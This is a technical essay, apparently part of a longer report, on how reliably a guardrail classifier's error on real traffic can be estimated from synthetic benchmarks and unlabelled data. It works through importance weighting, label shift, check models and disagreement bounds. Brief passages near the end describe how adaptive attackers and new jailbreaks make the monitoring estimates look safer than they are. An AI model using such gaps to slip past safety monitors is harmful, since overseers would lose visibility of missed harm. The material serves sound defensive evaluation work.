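Each bound and repair so far has depended on something that unlabelled traffic cannot confirm, and no method could avoid this. A classifier's target error is "identifiable" if someone with unlimited labelled source data and unlabelled target data could work it out exactly. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that the target error of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if the developer's assumptions, together with those data, leave exactly one possible probability of harm for each target message.

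### Two worlds with the same traffic

In the running example, the classifier's error on the traffic is 2.03%. If users sent the same messages but the correct label for every message were reversed, the error would be 97.97%. The benchmark, the traffic and the classifier's flags are identical in both cases, so any calculation that uses only these gives the same answer in both and must be wrong in at least one.

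The worlds can differ by less than this. Suppose 6% of the traffic is a kind of request that the benchmark lacks and the classifier never flags. The error is then six percentage points higher if the policy prohibits these requests than if it permits them.

The general proof starts from any two worlds that fit the data but in which some messages have different probabilities of harm. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that labels these messages "safe" where the probability is higher in the first world and "unsafe" where it is lower. This classifier has a higher error in the first world, and unlabelled messages cannot show which world is real. Garg and colleagues chose the classifier to suit the two worlds, so a particular deployed classifier might have the same error in both, but a developer would need a further assumption to know that.

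*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for classifiers that may return several plausible labels. A guardrail of this kind could answer "safe", "unsafe" or both, and a developer might require the answer to include "unsafe" for 95% of unsafe messages. Suppose the guardrail gives low harm scores to requests written as stories. All the stories might be safe, or many might be harmful. A rule that meets the 95% requirement in both cases must include "unsafe" in its answer for many stories, which is unnecessary if they are all safe. The proof allows unlimited unlabelled traffic, so collecting more does not help. Without labels or assumptions about the shift, a safety team can guarantee a low miss rate only by accepting extra flags.

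Han and colleagues point out that their result doesn't rule out guarantees under covariate shift or label shift. Each of these assumptions leaves only one possible set of label probabilities, as long as the benchmark also covers the traffic. But they can leave different ones. Suppose a benchmark and its traffic contain three kinds of message:

| Kind of message | Benchmark, unsafe | Benchmark, safe | Traffic, labels unknown |
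|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 45% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Ambiguous | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Plainly harmless | 0% | 45% | 89.1% |

A classifier that flags only the openly harmful messages has a 5% error rate on the benchmark. Under covariate shift, half of the ambiguous traffic is unsafe, as on the benchmark, so the error rate on traffic is also 5%. Under label shift, the same data are consistent with 1% of traffic being unsafe and a tenth of those unsafe messages being ambiguous, so the error rate is 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the estimate under covariate shift.

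Garg and colleagues make this point with a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions. They state that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. In the example above, a classifier that also flagged a random half of the ambiguous messages would have an error of 5% under either assumption. But no method, including the confidence-based one that Garg and colleagues propose, can be right in both cases for classifiers in general. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) describes the type of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

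### Covariate shift: reweighting the benchmark's mistakes

Under covariate shift, the classifier has the same probability of being wrong about a given message x in both domains, written e(x). Averaging over the traffic gives

target error = Σ p_T(x) × e(x) = Σ p_S(x) × w(x) × e(x), where w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

The second sum is an average over the benchmark, where labels exist. With importance weighting, a developer can count each benchmark mistake w(x) times and divide the total by the number of benchmark messages.

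Suppose role-play prompts make up 1% of the benchmark and 12% of the traffic, and the role-play prompts in both are otherwise alike. The classifier gets 20 of the benchmark's 100 role-play prompts wrong, and 330 of the other 9,900. To match the traffic, each role-play mistake counts 12 times and each other mistake 0.89 times, so the estimated error rises from 3.5% to 5.3%.

In practice nobody knows w(x), but a domain discriminator can estimate it. If the discriminator trains on equal numbers of messages from each domain and gives x a probability p of being traffic, the estimated weight is p / (1 − p).

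The calculation requires overlap, which means that every kind of message in the traffic must also occur in the benchmark. Otherwise w(x) is infinite for some traffic, and the benchmark has no errors on those messages to count. The finite-sample guarantees in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also require the weights to stay within fixed limits.

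#### How the weights explode

The discriminator described earlier tells the synthetic benchmark from real traffic with 98% accuracy. If it is equally accurate on both, it classifies 2% of the benchmark and 98% of the traffic as real. The 200 benchmark prompts it classifies as real each get a weight of 49, and the other 9,800 each get about 0.02. One more mistake among the 200 raises the estimated error by about half a percentage point, while one more among the 9,800 hardly changes it.

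A common summary is the effective sample size, which is the number of labelled prompts divided by their mean squared weight. Here it is about 208, so the 10,000 labelled prompts estimate the error about as precisely as 208 random labelled messages from the traffic would. An error estimate of 3.5% would have a margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the effective sample size to the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions, which equals the mean squared weight minus one. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that a few samples with large weights can make an importance-weighted estimate become extremely large.

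Even 208 is generous, because it treats all real-looking messages as interchangeable. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that in many settings the number of samples needed is roughly

exp(KL divergence of the target from the source)

The KL divergence is the average of log w(x) over target messages. For text, it can add up word by word. If each word of a typical real message is about 10% more probable in the traffic than on the benchmark, it adds roughly 0.1 to the divergence. For 100-word messages, the divergence is then about 10, and the estimate needs about 22,000 benchmark messages. For 200-word messages, the estimate needs nearly 500 million.

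The usual check on whether an estimate has settled is the variance computed from the sample, which Chatterjee and Diaconis call inherently unreliable for this purpose. If the benchmark is missing the messages that should carry large weights, the remaining weights look well behaved, so the check may not reveal the problem.

The missed share can be easier or much harder to estimate than the overall error. For a rare event, the estimate depends on how far the benchmark diverges from the traffic in which the event occurs, here the harmful messages that the classifier misses. If those messages resemble the benchmark's own misses, which are 2.5% of its prompts, the formula requires about 40 benchmark messages. A random sample of traffic would need about 2,000 because it contains fewer harmful messages, and only 0.05% of traffic is missed harm. If the missed harm in the traffic takes forms that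 the benchmark lacks, no number of benchmark messages is enough.

#### How much do synthetic and real text overlap?

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared real chatbot users with 24 language models that simulated users pursuing the same goals. They had a language model describe each user's behaviour and converted the descriptions into numerical features. A linear classifier separated real from simulated users with 90.9% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. If the accuracy were equal on both groups, 10,000 simulated conversations would have an effective sample size of at most about 1,100 at 90.9% accuracy and 37 at 99.6%. One simulator that the researchers examined in detail lacked the real users' terse messages and added greetings and gratitude that real users seldom expressed.

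These conversations were about coding and writing, not harmful requests. The gap was also much smaller for features taken from the raw conversations, which Mehri and colleagues attribute to shared topics and vocabulary. The amount of overlap therefore depends on the features a developer chooses.

Language models can also distinguish evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts without being trained for the task. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation or from deployment, and their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In a separate experiment, the identity of the model that generated a deployment transcript explained 11% of the variation in the judges' scores, so part of the signal came from the assistant's side of the conversation. A trained discriminator would probably do better.

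Overlap can fail completely within one class. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes guardrails for two financial applications at JPMorgan, trained on data in which every unsafe example was synthetic and every harmless one was a real user query. If a developer weighted such a dataset to resemble traffic, nearly all the weight would go to the harmless real queries. The developer would then estimate that almost no traffic was unsafe and that the guardrail missed almost nothing. Yet 114 of the 581 real queries in the human-annotated test set for prompt injection were unsafe.

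#### Weighting on fewer features

A developer can make overlap more likely by computing weights from a few learned features instead of the full text. Jiao and colleagues point out that weights computed from the full input must account for every change between the domains, even those unrelated to the label. In their error bounds, the data needed to estimate the weights more accurately grows quickly with the number of features. With their smoothness parameter set to 1, halving the part of the bound that comes from estimating the weights takes about 16 times as much data with two features, and about 4,000 times as much with ten.

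The drawback is that covariate shift must also hold for the features, and Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when a learned representation loses information. Their experiments measure the accuracy of classifiers trained with the weights, not how well the weights predict an existing classifier's error.

For safety data, covariate shift's assumption that a text would get the same label in both domains is fairly plausible if the same annotators label both under one written policy. But synthetic benchmarks often take their labels from the instruction given to the generator. An annotator may consider a prompt safe even though the generator was told to write an unsafe one, so the same text would have different labels in the two domains. Having annotators relabel the benchmark would fix this, but not the lack of overlap between the domains.

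### Label shift: prevalence from the flag rate

Under label shift, the classifier's miss rate and false-positive rate carry over to the traffic. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use this to estimate prevalence from the classifier's outputs alone. For two classes, the flag rate q in the traffic is

q = π × (1 − m) + (1 − π) × f

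Here π is the unknown prevalence, and the benchmark supplies the miss rate m and the false-positive rate f. Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the running example, the classifier flags 2.93% of the traffic, so π = (0.0293 − 0.02) / 0.93 = 1%. The estimated error is then 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.03%, which matches the true error.

The method also requires the benchmark to contain examples of each class, and the classifier to flag unsafe messages at a different rate from safe ones, since equal rates would make the denominator zero. A developer can check both requirements on the benchmark. The classifier does not need to be accurate or well calibrated. Sampling error still matters when harm is rare, because the numerator is a small difference between two small numbers. With 5,000 safe prompts on the benchmark, the uncertainty in f alone gives the prevalence estimate a margin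 of about 0.4 percentage points, so an estimate of 1% could reflect a true prevalence anywhere from 0.6% to 1.4%.

A failure of the assumption is far more serious. The table shows the formula's output when one of the two rates changes in the traffic and true prevalence stays at 1%.

| Rates in the traffic | Flag rate | Estimated prevalence | Estimated error | True error | Estimated missed share | True missed share |
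|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both carry over | 2.93% | 1.00% | 2.03% | 2.03% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Miss rate 50% | 2.48% | 0.52% | 2.02% | 2.48% | 0.026% | 0.50% |
| False-positive rate 3% | 3.92% | 2.06% | 2.06% | 3.02% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| False-positive rate 1% | 1.94% | below zero | none | 1.04% | none | 0.05% |

When the classifier misses half of the unsafe messages, the method estimates an overall error of 2.0%, fairly close to the true 2.5%, but its estimate of the share of messages that are unsafe and missed is about 19 times too low. Because fewer messages are flagged, the method estimates about half the true prevalence of unsafe messages, then applies the benchmark's 5% miss rate to that estimate.

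The estimated error could hardly have revealed a problem, because it is an average of the benchmark's two error rates, weighted by prevalence, and so always lies between 2% and 5%. If the classifier wrongly flagged 17.4% of safe traffic, as Fomin's probe did with unfamiliar business emails, the method would estimate prevalence at about 17% and the error at 2.5%, while the true error would be 17.3%.

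#### Is label shift plausible for safety data?

Lipton and colleagues regard label shift as natural when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. A synthetic benchmark partly fits this pattern, because the generator receives the label first and writes a message to fit it. In real traffic, a user writes the message first, and an annotator then labels it by applying the policy. Nothing in this process would make real users' harmful messages resemble the generator's.

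Unlabelled data can test label shift, the assumption that each class looks the same in both domains and only prevalence differs. If half of the benchmark is unsafe, label shift implies that the benchmark and traffic distributions overlap by at least half, whatever the traffic's prevalence. A discriminator shown equal numbers of examples from each can then identify their source correctly at most 75% of the time, or 74.5% if 1% of the traffic is unsafe. An accuracy of 98% would therefore refute label shift, as would accuracies like those that Mehri and colleagues found.

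There is also evidence of differences within the unsafe class. In Young's comparison of guardrails, the public prompts were explicitly harmful, while the newly written ones hid the harm in context. Results from Lakara and colleagues also suggest such differences. Their guardrail for off-topic queries, trained on synthetic violations, classified 76% of real test queries correctly. It caught some violations, but because 77% of the test queries were safe, answering "safe" every time would have been slightly more accurate.

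A developer could make a weaker assumption, since the formula needs only the two error rates to be the same on synthetic and real messages, not the full distribution of messages. This assumption could hold even if a discriminator can recognise synthetic prose, because the classifier may ignore the differences in style. But the developer would then be assuming most of what they wanted to find out, which is whether the miss rate stays the same on real traffic.

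#### Two batches of traffic

The error can also be estimated without the benchmark's rates if two unlabelled datasets have different, known prevalences. Kumagai and colleagues train classifiers from such datasets, and the same algebra can evaluate an existing classifier. Suppose user-reported conversations are 20% unsafe and ordinary ones 1%, and the classifier flags 11.6% of the first batch and 2.48% of the second. A 19-point difference in prevalence adds 9.12 points to the flag rate, so 1 − m − f is 9.12/19 = 0.48. Substituting this into the formula for either batch gives a false-positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 50%, a failure that the benchmark-based estimate did not reveal.

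This works only if the classifier scores reported and unreported harm similarly, but users may well report the more blatant cases. It also depends on knowing the two prevalences, which usually requires labels.

### Entropic Projection Alignment: matching chosen statistics

Full importance weights are hard to estimate, and label shift allows only one number to change. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in between. A developer chooses statistics, such as the share of messages above a certain length, and measures their averages in the traffic. The method finds weights that give the benchmark the same averages while changing it as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. The estimated target error is the weighted share of mistakes on the benchmark.

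The weights have a simple form. If Φ(x) is the list of statistics for message x, its weight is proportional to

exp(ξ · Φ(x))

where ξ contains one number per statistic. Finding ξ is a convex optimisation problem with a unique solution, and it took a few seconds in the paper's experiments.

Three conditions determine whether the estimate is good:

- **The averages must be attainable.** If 5% of the traffic is in a language that the benchmark lacks, no weighting can give the benchmark that share. The method then settles for the nearest attainable averages.
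- **The statistics must capture how classifiers disagree.** For any two classifiers in the chosen class, some weighted sum of the statistics must show where they give different answers. The divergence term from the Ben-David bound is then zero for the weighted benchmark.
- **One classifier must do well in both domains.** The remaining gap between estimated and true error is at most λ, the best joint error on the weighted benchmark and the traffic.

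Amoukou and colleagues give an example in which matching the wrong statistics fails. Suppose a feature equals −2 in half of the traffic and +2 in the other half, while the weighted benchmark is split evenly between −1 and +1. Both averages are zero, so they match exactly, but a classifier could be right at ±1 and wrong at ±2.

The choice of statistic also matters in the running example. If the only statistic is whether the classifier flags a message, the method gives the benchmark's flagged prompts a total weight of 2.93% and its unflagged prompts 97.07%. On the benchmark, 4.9% of unflagged prompts are unsafe, because half of all prompts are. Matching the flag rate exactly leaves that share unchanged, so the estimated error is 4.8%, while assuming label shift gives 2.03% from the same flag rate.

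#### Experiments on tables of data

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method with decision-tree models on tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning. They divided every column into ten ranges and matched the share of examples in each range, along with the distribution of the model's predictions. They measured error as the average gap between predicted probabilities and true labels, rather than as the share of wrong decisions.

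Entropic Projection Alignment was tested on 292 covariate shifts, made by splitting data on income, credit or health by the values of one column. Most of one part went into the target and 10% of it stayed in the source, which guaranteed some overlap. The method's estimates of the model's error were off by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on average, depending on how much the shift had changed that error. Estimates using weights from a domain discriminator were off by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Entropic Projection Alignment detected 76.5% of the shifts that raised the error and gave false alarms for 5.6% of the others. The discriminator detected about as many but gave false alarms for 17.1%.

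When prevalence changed as well, from 20% in the source to 50% in the target, the new method's estimates were off by 3.1 to 6.4 points, and those from the discriminator's weights by 9.8 to 24.9. The researchers also tested both methods on US census data from different states and years. Where the true error had risen by 24 to 34 points, the new method was off by 5.5 points and the discriminator's weights by 16.7.

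These are good results, especially for shifts that are neither pure covariate shift nor pure label shift. They provide little evidence about text, which Amoukou and colleagues leave to future work. A language model with 4,096 features would need more than 36,000 independent statistics under the same ten-range scheme, far more than 10,000 benchmark prompts could match. A developer would have to choose a short list of statistics and, without labels, would have no direct way to tell whether it captures the disagreements that matter. Even an average estimation error of one percentage point would be large for a classifier whose true error is 2%, and it would be twenty times the missed share in the running example.

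### What unlabelled traffic can refute

The table sets out how each assumption fares for a synthetic benchmark and real traffic.

| Assumption | Plausibility | What unlabelled traffic can refute | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift with overlap | Stable labels are plausible under one policy and one team of annotators; overlap is doubtful | Overlap, or the estimated weights | That the same text deserves the same label |
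| Label shift | Very doubtful, since generators and users write differently | The whole assumption, if a discriminator is too accurate | That the unsafe messages match |
| Both error rates carry over | Possible for ordinary safe messages, doubtful for harmful ones | Some cases, such as an estimated prevalence below zero | The miss rate |
| Good joint classifier and well-chosen statistics | The classifier probably exists under one policy; the right statistics for text are unknown | Whether the benchmark can match the traffic's averages | That λ is small for the weighted benchmark |

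The discriminator test for class weights also works for weights on individual messages. If a fresh discriminator can separate the weighted benchmark from the traffic, the weights are wrong or the overlap is too small. A second test is whether the weighted benchmark has the same flag rate as the traffic, as it should. Neither test gives any information about the traffic's labels.

To test whether error rates carry over from synthetic data to real traffic, a developer can estimate prevalence with several different classifiers. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error, at least one classifier's error rates have changed. Agreement is weaker evidence, because classifiers trained on similar synthetic data may miss the same real attacks.

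### New policies and users who adapt

If a company bans a kind of request that makes up 0.5% of its traffic and that the classifier lets through, the error rises by 0.5 percentage points. The messages and the flag rate stay the same, so none of the estimates described above change.

A developer who knows that the policy has changed can treat it as part of the input, x. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image guardrails this way, showing them the same image under policies that require different answers. One of its measures gives credit for a pair only if the guardrail gets both answers right. Once x includes the policy, the correct label for each x can stay fixed, and a new policy changes only the mix of inputs. But a benchmark labelled under the old policy has no overlap with inputs under the new policy until someone relabels it.

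Covariate shift can still hold when users adapt by inventing a new jailbreak, but the benchmark has no example of that jailbreak to reweight, so the weighted average leaves it out.

Successful attackers can make the traffic look safer under the label-shift formula, because each harmful message that escapes the classifier lowers the flag rate. Suppose attackers double the prevalence in the running example from 1% to 2% and raise the miss rate from 5% to 52.5%. The flag rate falls only from 2.93% to 2.91%, and the estimated error stays at 2.03%. But the true error rises to 3.01%, and the number of missed harmful messages rises from 5 to 105 per 10,000 messages.

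## Can domain-adapted models stand in for missing labels?

If nobody can label the traffic, a developer can have another model label it and count how often the classifier disagrees. Chuang and colleagues do this with check models, which use domain adaptation to learn invariant features from the labelled benchmark and the unlabelled traffic. These features are used only to improve the substitute labels, and the classifier under evaluation stays unchanged. The method assumes that at least one check model labels the traffic well, which a developer cannot confirm from unlabelled traffic.

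### Two inequalities

Let h be the classifier and c a check model. A check model qualifies if its source error plus a weighted distance between its benchmark and traffic features stays below a chosen limit. The proxy risk is the largest share of traffic messages on which h disagrees with any qualifying check model. The first inequality is

target error of h ≤ proxy risk + target error of the best check model

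By the triangle inequality, as in the first step of the proof of the Ben-David bound, the target error of h is at most its disagreement with a check model c on the target data, dis_T(h, c), plus the target error of c. The best check model's disagreement with h cannot exceed the proxy risk, so the target error of h is at most the proxy risk plus the target error of the best check model.

If one qualifying check model labels the traffic perfectly, the proxy risk is an upper bound on the classifier's error. If the best qualifying model is wrong on 5% of the traffic, the classifier's error can exceed the proxy risk by up to five percentage points. The developer can't measure the best model's error, much as they can't measure λ in the older bound.

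The second inequality limits how far off the estimate can be in either direction:

|proxy risk − target error of h| ≤ target error of the worst check model

The first inequality limits how far the proxy risk can fall below h's true error. It also cannot exceed that error by much, because h and c disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so dis_T(h, c) is at most the sum of their errors.

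A check model can qualify under any limit and still mislabel every traffic message. In the one-dimensional example by Zhao and colleagues, one encoder aligned the features perfectly and allowed perfect accuracy on the benchmark, but reversed every label in the traffic. A classifier that made no mistakes in either domain would disagree with a check model that used that encoder on every traffic message, so the classifier's proxy risk would be 100%.

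### Computing the estimate

For a safety classifier, the algorithm would go like this:

1. Train a check model, with its own encoder and label head, on the labelled benchmark and the unlabelled traffic, with the same objective as in domain-adversarial training.
2. Set the limit slightly above the value that this objective reaches.
3. Keep training the check model, now to disagree with the classifier on traffic, with a penalty if the original objective rises.
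4. After each pass through the data, compute the original objective on held-out examples. If it is within the limit and the disagreement is the highest so far, record the disagreement.
5. After a fixed number of passes, report the highest recorded disagreement as the estimated error.

A check model trained on the same benchmark as the classifier may agree with it too often. The third step therefore trains the check model further to find other ways of labelling the traffic that fit the benchmark and the alignment equally well. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so the classifier can be a black box.

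### Results on images and reviews

Chuang and colleagues tested the method on 12 pairs of digit datasets and six pairs of photo collections of everyday objects. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true target error, in percentage points. "Ordinary" classifiers were trained only on source data, while "adapted" ones used domain-adversarial training. The divergence bound leaves out λ. The confidence method adds the drop in the classifier's average confidence to its source error.

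| Classifiers | Check models | Divergence bound | Confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, digits | 7.3 | 45.0 | 40.6 |
| Ordinary, objects | 3.4 | 28.1 | 10.6 |
| Adapted, digits | 4.3 | 12.4 | 24.2 |
| Adapted, objects | 2.1 | 11.4 | 8.8 |

Check models were the most accurate in every row. For ordinary classifiers, their estimates also correlated with the true errors, at 0.88 on digits and 0.995 on objects. But these classifiers can have very high error rates under such shifts, up to about 73% on one digit pair in a later study. A gap of seven points is fairly small compared with errors that large, but it would be more than three times the total error of the classifier in the running example.

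The later study, *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), repeated the test on more kinds of data and compared it with a new method that uses several check models. The new method marks each target example where the check models' majority label differs from the classifier's. It then retrains the check models with a small weight on the majority labels for those examples, and repeats the process for several rounds. The estimated error is the share of examples marked at the end. One version of the method aligns the features, and the other trains ordinary models from different random starting points. The table again shows average gaps in percentage points for ordinary classifiers.

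| Data | Single check model | Aligned ensemble | Unaligned ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 8.5 | 2.3 | 16.4 |
| Everyday objects | 3.3 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Corrupted photos | 5.3 | 2.2 | 14.9 |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 11.9 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Product reviews | 2.1 | 1.8 | 6.5 |

The results behind these averages varied widely between pairs. For the single check model on digits, the standard deviation across pairs was 14.2 points, so at least one estimate must have been badly wrong. Chen and colleagues also found that the single check model tends to overestimate error on digits and corrupted photos, which they attribute to the search for disagreement.

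The product reviews are the most relevant data because they are text with two classes. A gap of 2.1 points is good, compared with 29 for the classifier's average confidence. But every product type had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, so prevalence didn't differ between them, and alignment can fail when it does. The models were also small networks that took word frequencies as input.

The method was much worse at identifying which reviews the classifier had mislabelled, with an F1 of 0.42. When the estimated and true error totals are about equal, precision and recall are too, so roughly 58% of the disagreements fell on reviews the classifier had labelled correctly, and the method missed a similar share of the classifier's real mistakes. The estimated total was close to the true one largely because the false alarms and missed mistakes cancelled out.

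No published work seems to have tested aligned check models on a moderation classifier. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach* (2021) noted that nobody had studied invariant-feature methods for hate speech across datasets, and later work in that area mostly uses them to improve classifiers rather than to estimate their error. *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (2023) extends the check-model idea, but also for images. It starts from the same triangle inequality but takes its substitute labels from the target features alone. Faulkner and colleagues do predict guardrail errors, but without domain adaptation.

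### How deep the encoder should be

The estimate depends on which check models qualify, and a flexible encoder allows more bad ones to qualify because it can align the domains incorrectly in more ways. Chuang and colleagues kept the total number of layers fixed and moved the boundary between encoder and label head. Depending on where the boundary was, the adapted networks' performance varied by up to 19.5% on one digit task and 10.4% on another.

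The boundary can be chosen without target labels by applying the method to the adapted models themselves. For each possible boundary, a search finds the adapted model that disagrees most with a second set of check models, and the boundary with the smallest such disagreement is chosen. Two models can't both be right where they disagree, so a large disagreement proves that at least one of them is poor. In the experiments, this identified the best boundary accurately, and the choice of check models made little difference.

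The proxy risk also followed the true target error closely during adversarial training. It could therefore help a developer judge when to stop training, since target accuracy can rise and then fall while source accuracy keeps improving.

### Shared blind spots

For two classes, the gap between disagreement and true error has an exact formula. The classifier and a check model disagree on a message when exactly one of them is wrong. Chen and colleagues derive an equivalent of

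disagreement − classifier's error = check model's error − 2 × share that both get wrong

The estimate is exact if the classifier shares half of the check model's mistakes. If it shares more than half, the estimate is too low.

Suppose the running example's miss rate rises to 50% in traffic. Of every 10,000 messages, the classifier misses 50 unsafe ones and wrongly flags 198 safe ones, for an error rate of 2.48%. The table shows the results four check models would give.

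| Check model | Its own mistakes | Mistakes shared with the classifier | Disagreements | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 248 | 2.48% |
| Mistakes unrelated to the classifier's | 200 | 5 | 438 | 4.38% |
| Same blind spots as the classifier | 200 | 180 | 88 | 0.88% |
| Exactly aligned with the half-unsafe benchmark | 4,900 | 198 | 4,752 | 47.52% |

The second and third check models are equally accurate, but one estimate is five times the other. The third shows the risk of using a check model that learned harm from the same synthetic prompts as the classifier. If it also misses 48 of the 50 messages the classifier missed, only the other two show up as disagreements, and the models' agreement on the 48 is mistaken for accuracy.

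Overlapping mistakes can also make the estimate more accurate. In some of the image experiments, Chen and colleagues' estimates were within about 10 points of the true value, even though the check model was wrong on more than 60% of the target data. The second inequality would have allowed the estimates to be off by more than 60 points.

Pushing the check model to disagree with the classifier is meant to expose errors that both would otherwise make, and it may do so for a kind of request that the benchmark lacks. The check model can flag such requests without losing accuracy on benchmark prompts, so it will learn to flag them if the alignment limit allows. This happens whether the policy prohibits the requests or permits them. In the earlier example, where such requests make up 6% of the traffic, the estimate can rise by six points in either case, even though the classifier is right to allow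 the requests if the policy permits them.

McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, measured shared mistakes directly, without alignment or training classifiers to disagree. They trained two very different classifiers to rate the severity of network activity, using real normal traffic combined with synthetic attacks. One was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other compared each case with the most similar training examples. Each was wrong on about 19 to 20% of cases. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong on 13.4%. The classifiers disagreed on 13.8% of cases, so using disagreement to estimate the forest's error would have given a figure more than five percentage points too low. A heavier forest raised accuracy slightly, but the two classifiers disagreed less and their errors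 became more correlated.

Large language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that nearly all pairs of models gave the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. The overlap was greater for models with the same developer or base architecture, and for more accurate models. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer to four of 198 science problems because of a shared convention or assumption, not counting two doubtful cases. These mistakes, which no check based on agreement can detect, affected 2% of the problems, about the same as the running example's entire error.

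Using another company's guardrail as the check may not avoid shared blind spots, because guardrails from different companies can have training data or a base model in common. According to *TRACE* (2026), Google's ShieldGemma and the first three generations of Meta's Llama Guard all used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, along with in-house data. Aegis Guard started from Llama Guard, and *ThinkGuard* (2025) describes its behaviour as closely resembling Llama Guard's.

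### When prevalence differs

The last row of the table follows from the flag-rate argument against exact alignment. A check model that makes no mistakes on the half-unsafe benchmark must flag half the traffic, so at best it catches all 100 unsafe messages and wrongly flags 4,900 safe ones. Looser alignment helps only a little. If the best discriminator is 55% accurate, the check model still flags at least 40% of the traffic, and the estimated error is at least 37.5%.

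The camera-trap photos are the closest test of this problem, since the mix of species differed between the training and target data. The single check model did worse on these photos than on any other dataset, and the ensemble without alignment did best. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to misaligned features, and say that choosing the better version takes some prior knowledge of the data. A developer whose benchmark is half unsafe knows that its class mix differs from that of real traffic, which is a reason not to align.

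Reweighting the benchmark to the traffic's prevalence before training the check model would remove the forced mistakes. But a developer who knows the prevalence can bound the error without a check model. In this example, 1% of the traffic is unsafe and the classifier flags 2.48%, so its error is between 1.48%, if it catches every unsafe message, and 3.48%, if it catches none. That range is two percentage points wide, which is smaller than any of the single check model's average gaps in the tests on ordinary classifiers.

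### Settings, cost and the disagreement loss

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) object that the method gives only an estimate, because its bounds are impractical to compute, and that it relies on several approximations and many settings. They instead train critics without alignment. Users of Chuang and colleagues' released code set a limit on the check model's objective and a weight for the disagreement step. In the retest, Chen and colleagues set the limit 5% or 10% above the value reached in the first stage and used learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001, depending on the dataset.

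The limit is the most troublesome setting. Raising it lets more check models qualify, which can only increase the proxy risk, and unlabelled traffic doesn't show which value is right. So a developer could get a wide range of error estimates from the same data.

Compute is a problem too. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) left the method out of a comparison of a million saved models because each one would have needed its own adapted check model. Rosenfeld and Garg say that the method does not scale to modern deep networks. This matters less for a company with one deployed classifier, although it would have to repeat the process whenever the classifier or the traffic changed. Training only a small adapter on a frozen language model would reduce the compute needed.

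The criticism of the disagreement loss is easier to answer. Gradient descent can't directly maximize the number of disagreements, so training needs a smooth substitute. Chuang and colleagues suggest negative cross-entropy in their paper, according to Rosenfeld and Garg. That loss puts no limit on the reward for confidence in a disagreement, so the check model can score very well by disagreeing confidently on a few messages and agreeing on the rest, which would make the measured disagreement too low. The released code instead uses the distance between the two models' predicted probabilities, as Chen and colleagues point out. This reward is limited, but it provides almost no gradient where the check model confidently agrees with the classifier, which is where it most needs to change. Rosenfeld and Garg found more disagreement in their experiments with a replacement loss. With two classes, their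 loss is equivalent to ordinary logistic loss with the classifier's label flipped, so a safety classifier's developer could adopt it with almost no extra work.

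## Can disagreement between classifiers give a usable bound?

A check model provides substitute labels, so its mistakes on the traffic limit how far a developer can trust the estimate. DIS², a 2023 method by Rosenfeld and Garg, instead trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the classifier on the benchmark and disagree with it on the traffic. The critic can mislabel most of the traffic and still give a valid bound, as long as its disagreement with the classifier rises from benchmark to traffic by at least as much as the classifier's true error does.

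### From an identity to a bound

The true labels, y\*, can be treated as one more classifier. The error of the deployed classifier h is then its disagreement with y\*, and for any other classifier c the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, c) = dis_T(h, c) − dis_S(h, c)

It follows by definition that

target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, y\*)

In the running example the error falls from 3.5% on the benchmark to 2.03% in traffic, so Δ(h, y\*) is −1.47 percentage points. Computing this difference requires labels for the traffic.

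Rosenfeld and Garg assume that some critic c in a simple class has a discrepancy at least as large as that of the true labels. The target error is then at most the source error plus Δ(h, c), which can be computed without labelled traffic. Their critics are linear classifiers applied to either the features of the network under test or its logits, the raw scores it gives each class. The critics need to be simple because an unrestricted critic could agree with the classifier on every benchmark prompt and disagree with it on everything else, which would make the bound close to 1 whenever the domains are easy to tell apart.

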